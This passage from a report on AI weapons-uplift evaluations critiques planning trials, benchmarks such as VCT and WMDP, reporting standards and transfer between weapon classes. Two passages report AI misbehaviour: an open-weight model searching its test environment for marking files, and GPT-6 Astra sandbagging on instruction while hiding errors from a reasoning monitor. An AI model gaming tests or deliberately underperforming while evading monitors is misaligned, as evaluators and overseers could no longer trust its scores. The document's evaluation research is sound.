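Laboratory trials take months and can only use harmless tasks. Planning studies avoid both limits because they end with a written plan. Researchers give participants a fictional attacker's goal and a few hours or days to plan how to achieve it. Some participants can use an AI model, while the rest have only the internet. Experts then score the plans, preferably without knowing which participants had a model.

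Grading written plans lets researchers ask about the dangerous task itself instead of a stand-in. They can also cover stages that Hong and colleagues' trial left out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and weapons for which there has been no laboratory trial. But the result is only an expert's opinion of a document.

### From null results to doubled scores

RAND and OpenAI both published controlled planning studies in 2024, and neither found clear uplift. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a model from summer 2023. Experts rated the plans about equally viable (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time). With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

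OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. People with the model did slightly better than those without it, but the differences were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions, but only they had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests.

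Much of the later evidence comes from Anthropic. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared seven companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes that trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Both models had their safeguards removed. The 2.53-fold uplift quoted in secondary accounts comes from the Opus 4 result.

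A 38-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, even in groups this small. Opus 4 more than doubled the average score. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the result as an important update to RAND's, and adds that plans written with Claude 4 models had far fewer critical failures, though every participant's plan still had some.

Measured uplift also depends on the scoring guide. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post, reports an uplift of about 2.1-fold for that older model. Under a later version of the guide, updated by Deloitte, the figure was 1.53-fold. If both figures describe the same trial, as seems likely, changing the guide removed about half of the measured gain.

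Ratios have a ceiling too. Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk, but with the comparison group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift. (It also set an alternative limit in raw scores.)

### Trials with trained scientists

Anthropic next asked a more highly trained group, PhD-level biologists with no weapons background, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus that is difficult to work with. The scoring guide has 18 critical points, and an error at any of them would make the whole procedure fail. The figures below come mainly from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

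| Model used | Days allowed | Average score (out of 1) | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 (secondary accounts) | 4.3 |

Protocols are getting better overall, but the results are noisy. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, although Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model at the time. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and each group had only ten people. A trial this size can show that a model beats the internet by a wide margin, but it can't reliably rank two similar models.

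Based on the original score of 0.67, Opus 4.5 gave a 1.97-fold uplift over its own comparison group. The later score of 0.61 would make the uplift about 1.8-fold if the comparison group's score stayed the same.

In the Mythos Preview trial, 12 people had access to the model and six had only the internet. The card says that the protocols written with the model were significantly better. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives 0.27 for the score without it. Both of the lower scores could be right, because the card also includes a comparison group from an earlier trial. The uplift would be about 1.7-fold over a score of 0.37, or 2.4-fold over 0.27.

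Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times without a human, with extra tools. The resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those the biologists wrote with its help. The biologists apparently added little to what the model could write alone. They would matter much more in a laboratory, where someone has to carry out the protocol.

Other trials used more open-ended tasks. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without one, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In June 2026, five teams used Claude Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and someone skilled at using language models. Anthropic reports that every plan had critical gaps.

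The same card describes a small chemistry trial in which seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet, all working alone. Anthropic reports moderate uplift overall and calls the gain over the comparison group significant. The plans looked plausible on paper but faced physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve. Because the comparison group had only three people, the trial is weak evidence of how much trained chemists gain, but it is a reason to run a larger one.

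### Amazon's study of all four classes

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published a much larger study in July 2026. One of the colleagues, Gary Ackerman, had helped to build START's database of past plots. They invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable entries across the four classes of weapon, though the group sizes they list add up to 531. The study tested an unreleased model, and Amazon used the results to decide what safeguards the model needed.

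Participants worked in one of three groups:

- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

Gupta and colleagues measured uplift in creating a plan by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans from both other groups (in chemistry, 45 plans against 92). They measured uplift in revising a plan separately, by comparing each crossover participant's second version with the first.

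A model may be better at creating plans than at revising them, or the reverse. For example, it could help someone who has no idea where to begin, yet miss the mistake in an existing plan. Graders in Anthropic's trials saw something similar when Mythos Preview elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them. In Amazon's study, creation and revision scores changed significantly in opposite directions in at least one class, so testing only one would have been misleading.

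The revision comparison had no control group that revised its plans without the model. The crossover group had four more hours and a night to think, so its plans might have improved even without it. The creation comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it had six hours to write a first plan.

At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The operational experts, who knew about terrorism, policing or military work, judged whether the attacker would evade the authorities and manage the non-scientific parts. Both groups also estimated how likely the whole plan was to work.

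Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one score at one stage showed a significant gain of at least 10% of the scale in both creation and revision. That threshold is one point on their 11-point scales or ten percentage points on a likelihood.

Only the radiological class met the threshold for material uplift, and the paper's summary describes it as "slightly above" that threshold. The paper marks this class as passing the whole rule, although its discussion mentions a significant technical gain only for creation. Biology and nuclear showed no material uplift. Chemistry showed no technical uplift, but it showed some operational uplift, close to the material level, when people revised their plans.

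Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards. A result that is retested because it was slightly above a threshold will often fall below it the second time, even if nothing has changed. Testing a second untreated group alongside the retest would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

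The biology result is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's trials. Amazon's rule cannot explain the difference, because the 38-point gain with Opus 4 was nearly four times the size the rule requires. Amazon's participants had six hours instead of two days, and the model and scoring guide were also different. Amazon's larger groups make its estimates more precise for the conditions it tested, but Anthropic's trials are better evidence of what people can get from a model without safeguards when they have more time.

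### Expert-level advice without technical uplift

Amazon's experts rated 69% of the chemistry material they assessed for quality of instruction as expert level, which they defined as advice as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The advice brought no technical uplift, which is a different measure from quality of instruction.

The expert-level rating has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether participants could have found equally good explanations online. It covers only what the model told them, not whether they understood the advice, asked about the right problems, or included the answers in their plans.

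Suppose a chemistry plan has ten technical steps, and people with only the internet get six right. The model explains those six very well but doesn't help with the other four. An expert might well rate most of its explanations highly, even though people who used the model would also get only six steps right.

The radiological result supports this reading, because that class showed uplift with almost the same share of expert-level material (68%). In biology the share was 19%, and the model still passed Amazon's test for expert-level instruction, which required 10%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline ability and does not distinguish one class from another.

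The model may still be useful for chemistry, because a chemistry graduate might have used the same advice to solve a problem that the less trained participants did not recognise. The gain in operational scores also suggests that the model helped with parts of the plan that required no chemistry.

### Predictions that nobody can check

A grader who gives a plan a 20% chance of working is making a forecast that nobody will ever test. In Amazon's study, technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of successful delivery, while operational experts gave them 25%. The operational experts may have taken more of the science for granted, or the technical experts may have been too pessimistic about it.

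Gupta and colleagues used START's database to find how often past plots succeeded. Of 387 plots that apparently aimed to release a chemical, 55% led to its use, but only 3% caused 100 or more casualties. For the chemical plans, the technical graders rated delivery and mass casualties almost equally likely. They may have assumed that an attack would achieve its aim once delivered, which most past attacks did not. But many past attacks were crude and less ambitious, so history is also a poor test of these forecasts.

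The comparison between groups is more reliable than the forecasts themselves. If graders are equally overoptimistic about every plan, their error cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. It would not cancel out if graders overrated plans written with a model more than the other plans. This could happen because language models write fluently and add detail easily, which could impress a grader even when the detail is wrong.

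Amazon's team tried to limit this. Facilitators removed phrases that revealed the use of a model, and the grading instructions told experts not to mark down short notes if the author could probably have supplied the missing detail. This instruction makes length less important, but it means graders have to guess what the author knew. If they were too generous to people without the model, the results would understate the uplift.

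Experts can also miss problems when they read a plan, as Steinöcker found when some of her computer-generated routes failed in the laboratory. Studies that only grade written plans don't include a laboratory test that could reveal such failures.

An exercise with a harmless aim raises a similar doubt. In June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and had each team plan how to protect a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outscored all three teams with specialists. In a repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists were slightly ahead, but Anthropic says the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'.

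Anthropic interprets the results as showing that the model largely closes the gap in expertise. This could be right, though the graders may also have missed differences that would matter in practice. In the repeat, the specialists noticed a biological trade-off that the model had not mentioned. The exercise also couldn't measure uplift directly, because every team had a model. The graders estimated that the first round's work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tried doing it that way.

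Researchers could check graders' accuracy safely by asking experts to grade plans for harmless laboratory procedures, then having technicians follow those plans exactly. This would show whether higher-scoring plans succeed more often and whether graders overrate text from a model. It would reduce some of the guesswork about the laboratory stages, but it would not test graders' judgement about secrecy or delivery.

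More graders would also help. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the world-leading specialists needed for a new weapon. But it objects that the judgement depends too much on subjective grading by a few experts, only three of them in chemistry, and that no outside group verified it. Those three disagreed sharply, so a different choice of reviewers could easily have changed the results.

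### Refusals and rules that can hide uplift

A model may refuse to give an answer it could produce. Participants in RAND's study used models with safeguards, so the study's null result partly reflects refusals. Anthropic usually tests versions without safeguards, but it says that such a version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

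Tests with safeguards on are the right way to estimate what an ordinary user can get from a product. They are much less useful for estimating what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Amazon's retest therefore shows that the protected model gave less help, but it does not show that the underlying ability had gone.

Strict statistical rules can also make real uplift harder to detect. Amazon's team compared many scores, and with enough comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. It therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, the cut-off would be 0.1%. By a standard calculation, a creation gain in the chemistry groups would have needed to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected, compared with half a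 standard deviation without the correction.

The requirement for a gain of 10% of the scale can also exclude large relative increases when success is unlikely. A rise from 2% to 8% would quadruple the chance of an attack, but it would not count as material because it is only six percentage points. In biology, the technical experts' average score for successful delivery was 7% with the model, so the gain could not have met the requirement even if every plan without the model had scored zero.

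The rule is more lenient about individual stages. Graders had to score each stage as if all the earlier ones had worked. If a plan has five stages, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has about an 8% chance. If a model raises one stage to 80%, that gain is twice what the rule requires, but the whole plan's chance rises only to about 10%. A result can therefore count as material even though it makes little difference to the plan's overall chance of success.

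It is a mistake to read "no material uplift" as "no uplift", and the reverse mistake is also possible. Future studies could still set a rule in advance, as Amazon did, and also publish the estimated gain on every score with its uncertainty. Readers who care about a quadrupling of a small risk could then look for one.

### One fatal error

Averages are especially misleading when a single mistake can ruin a plan. In Anthropic's virology trial, a participant who got 17 of the 18 critical points right would score well but still have a protocol that would not work. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and 10 of the 12 participants had at least four.

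If the failures were independent and equally likely at all 18 points, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would have no failures when the average is 4.3, compared with about 15 in a hundred when the average is 1.8. Halving the number of failures could therefore increase the number of working protocols many times over, so a modest improvement in the average could matter far more than earlier improvements of the same size.

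The choice of cut-off therefore matters. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal. Before testing Mythos Preview, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8, saying this better represented the bottlenecks people would face when carrying out a protocol. The calculation supports that reasoning, since hardly any protocols would work at an average of 4.5 failures. But Mythos Preview would have met the original cut-off, and making a cut-off harder to meet weakens the protection of having set it in advance.

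The failures are probably not independent. Most of the 12 participants had a similar number of them, so they may have been stuck on the same few points. If so, a newer model that solved those points could take many people from failure to a complete protocol at once, and the earlier averages would have been little help in predicting this. Reporting how many people fail at each point, without naming the points publicly, would show whether they are stuck on the same ones.

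A fatal error in a written plan may also matter less in practice, because a participant hands in a plan once, while an attacker who fails can look for the mistake and try again, perhaps with the model's help. Trying again takes time and materials, though, and some failures give little indication of their cause. But people can also fail at the bench with a perfect plan, as Anthropic points out about the virology protocol. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory trial, which it describes alongside its planning results, found no sign of uplift among eight people doing basic procedures, partly because everyone did surprisingly well.

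## Question sets and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A developer can run it on each new model and compare the score with earlier ones, without finding new participants and graders each time, as a planning study requires. This convenience makes benchmarks popular. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

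Specialists usually write the questions, and other specialists check them. The better benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score experts get on the same questions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 50% is a good score.

### Recall, troubleshooting and long tasks

The simplest questions test recall. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice benchmark with sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its chemistry section has 408 four-option questions, so random guessing would score about 25%. The writers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish and asked about related or more basic knowledge instead. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the benchmark was mainly meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

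Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by virologists for SecureBio, each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

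The marking is harsh, because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert has a 78% chance of judging each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 57% judges about 91% of the statements correctly. The model is still clearly ahead, but its lead is much smaller when measured by statement (91% to 78%) than by whole question (57% to 22%).

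LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general biology research. Questions in its ProtocolQA section contain published laboratory protocols with serious errors inserted, along with descriptions of the results of following them. The model has to find the fix. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

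The original ProtocolQA questions are multiple choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so the model has to answer in its own words. This version is harder and more realistic, since a person whose experiment has failed has no list of answers to choose from.

In a long task, the model produces a piece of work, often over many steps and with software tools. Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, for example, involve designing a complex procedure from start to finish. Such tasks can show whether a model keeps a plan consistent, which short questions cannot, but they are harder to mark automatically. Anthropic plans to drop one DNA design test because it doubts that a high score means the design would work. The test's automatic marking may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that would fail in practice.

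Models can also look for shortcuts during long tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On a different DNA design task, Beam searched the test environment for files that might contain the marking criteria or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but a model that found such files could score highly without having the skill.

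### Scores in 2026

The table shows scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, and for the 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared in November.

| Test | Model scores | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | GPT-6 Astra 56%; Claude Mythos 5.1 58% | 22% (average) |
| VCT, text-only questions | Beam 52%; best open-weight model 56% | 21% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | GPT-6 Astra 41% | 54% (80th percentile) |
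| WMDP chemistry | Beam 62%; best open-weight model 78% | Not given |
| Long-form virology, two tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1 81% and 87% | Not given |

The VCT still separates models from people but hardly separates the leading models from one another. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, the older Claude Mythos 5 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 0.55. On an earlier version of the test software, Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The best open-weight models also score about as well as the best closed ones, although Reflection used only the questions without images.

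On a similar SecureBio test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison also beat the expert figure of 31%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer show progress, which can happen at scores well below 100%. If the leading models are all stuck at just under 60%, the remaining questions may be very hard, or some of the official answers may be wrong or debatable. Experts could find out by reviewing the questions that every leading model gets wrong.

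OpenAI thinks that two of its four tests of whether models can help novices may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. Ho and Berg already considered LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated in June 2025. Yet GPT-6 Astra still scores below OpenAI's threshold on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Models may score high on multiple-choice questions partly because the right answer is among the options. But the threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so GPT-6 Astra could still be about as good as a typical expert.

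Refusals make some scores hard to interpret. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the expert consensus of 80%, but it scores 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. The model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so this test can't show whether it knows more than the experts. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by testing versions of its models without safeguards.

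### When novices use the models

A benchmark usually tests a model alone, but uplift depends on what a person can do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares models working alone with novices using them. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight benchmarks with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models from 2025. They spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

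The paper's headline odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) averages results from very different tests. On the VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI models, while experts without AI scored 22%.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the study did not test experts with models. The results therefore show that a model can make up for a lack of expertise on these questions, but not that expertise stops mattering once everyone has a model.

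The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. That result is less reliable because a few participants found the exam's questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data for that exam early.

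The novices probably lost accuracy because they had to decide when to believe a model. About 83% of those with access to models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who cannot judge the science will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

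Participants were poor judges of their own accuracy. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average with models and 35% without. Only 12% rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, although the study's analysis suggests that correcting major errors may account for more of the improvement than explanations do.

A model's own score therefore tends to overstate what a novice can get from it. The gap could shrink without new models if people learn when to trust existing ones. But more trust is not always better. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, the models gave wrong planning advice.

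Benchmarks also give people help that they would not have in a laboratory, because an expert has already written the question and decided which details to include. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice the important details before asking a model about them.

The study's evidence on safeguards is weaker than its summary suggests. According to the summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, but the analysis found only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. People may not mention every refusal. Several of the benchmarks also cover ordinary laboratory science, which models have little reason to refuse.

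### What model reports omit

Readers need to know how a developer obtained a score before they can judge it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It is a checklist that covers:

- the threat the test is relevant to, and the results that would show or rule out a dangerous ability
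- the number and type of questions, and how marking works
- the version of the model, its safeguards, and how the developer tried to get its best performance
- the scores, with their uncertainty, and a human baseline or another comparison
- how the results led to the developer's conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed

Some of these details could help an attacker. The developer should leave those out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body.

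STREAM rates only the reporting. A developer could describe a useless benchmark in perfect detail and get full marks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They gave no example questions, did not fully describe how the developers had prompted and equipped the models, and did not specify what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the results.

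What a report leaves out can change how its results look. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the VCT, in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On the version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology. Google DeepMind's report left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

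Those reports are from spring 2025, before STREAM appeared. For their biology tests, OpenAI and Reflection now give many of the details on the checklist, including the number of questions, the marking rules and expert scores. Reflection gives no human baseline for chemistry.

### One chemistry benchmark against seven in biology

Reflection ran seven biology benchmarks and a small trial with people. For chemical weapons, it ran one benchmark, the chemistry section of WMDP.

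Other developers have similar priorities. OpenAI puts biological and chemical risks in one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic's automated tests for these risks are all biological too, and it relies on expert reviewers for chemistry. Potential severity is a sensible reason to test biology first, but it is not evidence that models are less helpful with chemistry.

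*Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that this approach could miss a rise in chemical risk. It attributes a similar criticism to the OPCW's March 2026 report, but the commentary it cites is from November 2025, so the attribution is weak evidence of the OPCW's view. The developers' lists of tests are much better evidence that chemical risk is neglected.

The newsletter lists several other chemistry tests, including one with more than 30,000 prompts. It criticises them all for testing only whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry, and not whether it could help investigators find a secret weapons programme. That ability would be worth measuring, though the result would not show how much the same model could help an attacker.

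Reflection warns against reading too much into the WMDP score, one of the few chemistry results available. It points out that the benchmark asks models to choose between four answers, and that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". A model may recognise the right answer to each question without being able to combine that knowledge into a procedure or guide a user through it.

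The scores could also understate what the models know. Reflection followed a standard method in which software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, and counts that as its answer. The model does not write anything, so it has no chance to reason first, and reasoning usually helps on hard questions.

Reflection describes Beam's chemical knowledge as limited because Beam scored 62.4%, toward the low end of the 58.6% to 78.2% range among the models it compared. Beam looks much stronger against the human expert baseline of 43.3% for WMDP chemistry, which the newsletter quotes from a 2025 risk framework. If that second-hand figure is right, every model in Reflection's comparison beat the experts.

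The choice of baseline also affects Reflection's overall conclusion. Reflection compares Beam with other open-weight models to estimate how much releasing Beam would add to the risk. Beam scored highest on the human pathogen test, at 61%, about twice the expert figure, but four other open-weight models scored at least 60%. Reflection therefore judged that Beam added no material biological risk, and it reached the same conclusion for chemistry.

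This comparison works for deciding whether to release one more model. But if each new model is only slightly better than the last, the total risk could rise a lot without any single release seeming to add much.

### What low and high scores can show

Ho and Berg consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score "highly ambiguous". This is broadly right, but a low score is reassuring only if the model answered as well as it could. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. A low score from a capable model therefore no longer proves that it lacks the knowledge, although the experiment is not evidence that the model would underperform without being told to.

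Developers that want to rule out uplift for novices also need to compare the model's score with novices' scores rather than experts'. Reed and colleagues suggest that a score below the expert level can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but a model can help a novice without matching an expert. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with only the internet scored 5% on the VCT. A model that scored 15% would be well below the experts and could still help the novices considerably. The expert score is a sensible comparison for a model that might replace an expert.

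A low score that passes these checks shows that the model cannot reliably supply the tested knowledge by itself, so a novice who relied on it would often get wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about a model with web search, or about parts of the work that the test does not cover.

High scores that overstate how much a model helps novices are now the more common problem. In Reflection's trial, 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan how to produce a dangerous virus in a lab. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Both models had scored more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only VCT, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The models may have refused some requests, or the participants may not have known what to ask or how to use the answers.

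Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But everyone in the trial had a model, so the trial could not measure uplift relative to using only the internet. Rare successes also don't show up in an average, such as that of one participant with Kimi K3 who scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score.

A high score also does not mean that a person could carry out the model's advice. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could use o3, which had beaten most expert virologists on the VCT, yet they did not clearly complete more of the work. Researchers would need comparable trials of models with very different scores to find out how benchmark scores relate to laboratory results.

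## How far findings carry over between weapon classes

OpenAI uses biological tests as its indicator for chemical risk too, and most studies of people using AI are about biology. Applying this evidence to chemical weapons assumes that findings carry over between weapon classes. Some probably do, but a general finding, such as that models sometimes give novices wrong advice, is more likely to carry over than a specific number, such as the 5.2% of novices who finished the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial.

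### Conditions for a transfer

A result about one class is good evidence about another if:

- the same kind of barrier stops most people in both
- the tasks draw on similar skills
- users in both can tell in time whether the advice they got was right.

The kind of barrier matters because advice helps with only some barriers. Suppose a project needs both know-how and controlled materials. In one weapon class, a person has a 10% chance of working out the know-how and a 50% chance of getting the materials, so 5% of attempts succeed. In a second class, the chance of working out the know-how is also 10%, but the chance of getting the materials is only 0.1%, so 0.01% of attempts succeed. A model that doubles the chance of working out the know-how doubles the success rate in both classes, but it adds five successes per 100 attempts in the first class and only one per 10,000 in the second.

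A risk ratio can therefore carry over between weapon classes even when the absolute gain does not, but only if access to know-how is independent of access to materials. The two are probably linked, because a group that could obtain closely guarded material could probably also recruit specialists, and would then have less use for a model's advice.

Weapon class is a poor guide to whether two tasks require similar skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that skill with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a finding may not carry over even within biology. General habits, such as careful measurement and record-keeping, presumably carry over further. For a finding about uplift to carry over, the two tasks must also be alike in the parts where a model helps.

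Timely feedback lets people recover from bad advice. If a model's answers are right half the time, a user who can test four of them has a 94% chance of finding a right one, compared with 50% for a user who can test only one. This assumes that each test gives a clear result and that the model doesn't keep repeating the same mistake. In the DNA assembly task in Hong and colleagues' trial, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials made their last attempt with an unworkable plan. Eight weeks had not been enough for them to find and correct the mistake.

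### Barriers in each class

The table lists the most prominent kinds of barrier in each weapon class and the main public evidence from people using AI. Every class also has other barriers, including detection.

| Class | Barriers that stand out | Evidence from people using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | State control of fissile material | Written plans, for acquiring and moving material only |
| Radiological | Custody of radioactive sources | Written plans |
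| Chemical | Controlled chemicals, skill, danger to the maker | Written plans |
| Biological | Living material, skill, long waits for results | Written plans and laboratory trials |

For nuclear weapons, the main barrier is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A US National Academies committee judged in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) that getting enough of it is a bigger obstacle to an improvised device than expertise. MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on tacit knowledge, but they were writing about weapons that states design. Both could be right, because the committee expected an improvised device to be unreliable.

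The world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable fissile material at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an independent group of experts. In its *Nuclear Security Index*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, counts 22 countries that hold such material. International inspectors oversee little of it. Less than 1% of the highly enriched uranium is under international safeguards, by IPFM's figures, mostly because nuclear-armed states keep the rest for their weapons programmes. The barrier to obtaining this material therefore depends largely on how well those states guard and account for their stocks.

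Radiological weapons depend on radioactive sources. Hospitals and industrial firms use these sources for ordinary purposes, and regulators require them to keep the sources secure. A trial of whether novices can keep cells alive has little bearing on whether someone could get past these controls.

Chemistry has the wider mix of barriers that the OPCW's working group listed. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) adds that anyone could, in theory, make any chemical from readily available starting materials, but that the technical barriers are high for certain chemicals and "extremely high" for nerve agents. It also says that the wide availability of materials and instructions has lowered the barriers to entry. These judgements are compatible because a project can become easier to start while remaining very hard to finish.

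The danger to the maker also limits learning by trial and error. A student can repeat a harmless synthesis until it works, but a serious mistake with a highly toxic product could injure or kill the maker. A model's warnings about mistakes might therefore help more than they would in a trial with a harmless product, and confident wrong advice from it could end the attempt.

In biology, the material has to stay alive, and it can take days or weeks to find out whether a step has worked. An early mistake in a series of these steps therefore wastes more time than one that shows up the same afternoon.

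In the only public study to cover all four weapon classes, Gupta and colleagues found that uplift differed between them and concluded that "each domain must be evaluated independently". The study can't show how much of the difference comes from the weapons themselves, because the exercises also differed. The nuclear scenario had a different kind of attacker with a much larger budget, and its participants needed no previous course in the subject. The conclusion is sensible even if some of the difference came from the study's design, because a developer that tested only biology would have missed the radiological result.

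### Treaty and custody controls

Some barriers would remain even if a model gave perfect technical advice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with more than 190 member states, creates several of them. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon and requires member governments to apply its bans to people in their territory.

The Convention also lists certain chemicals in three schedules, which determine how closely governments must control them. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and related chemicals that have few or no peaceful uses, and has the strictest limits. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes on a large scale. Governments declare relevant activities to the OPCW, whose inspectors check the declarations. The Convention also restricts trade in scheduled chemicals.

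A better explanation of the chemistry does not change a supplier's legal duties. Someone who knows how to make a chemical may still need materials that suppliers cannot freely sell, and ordering them may attract attention.

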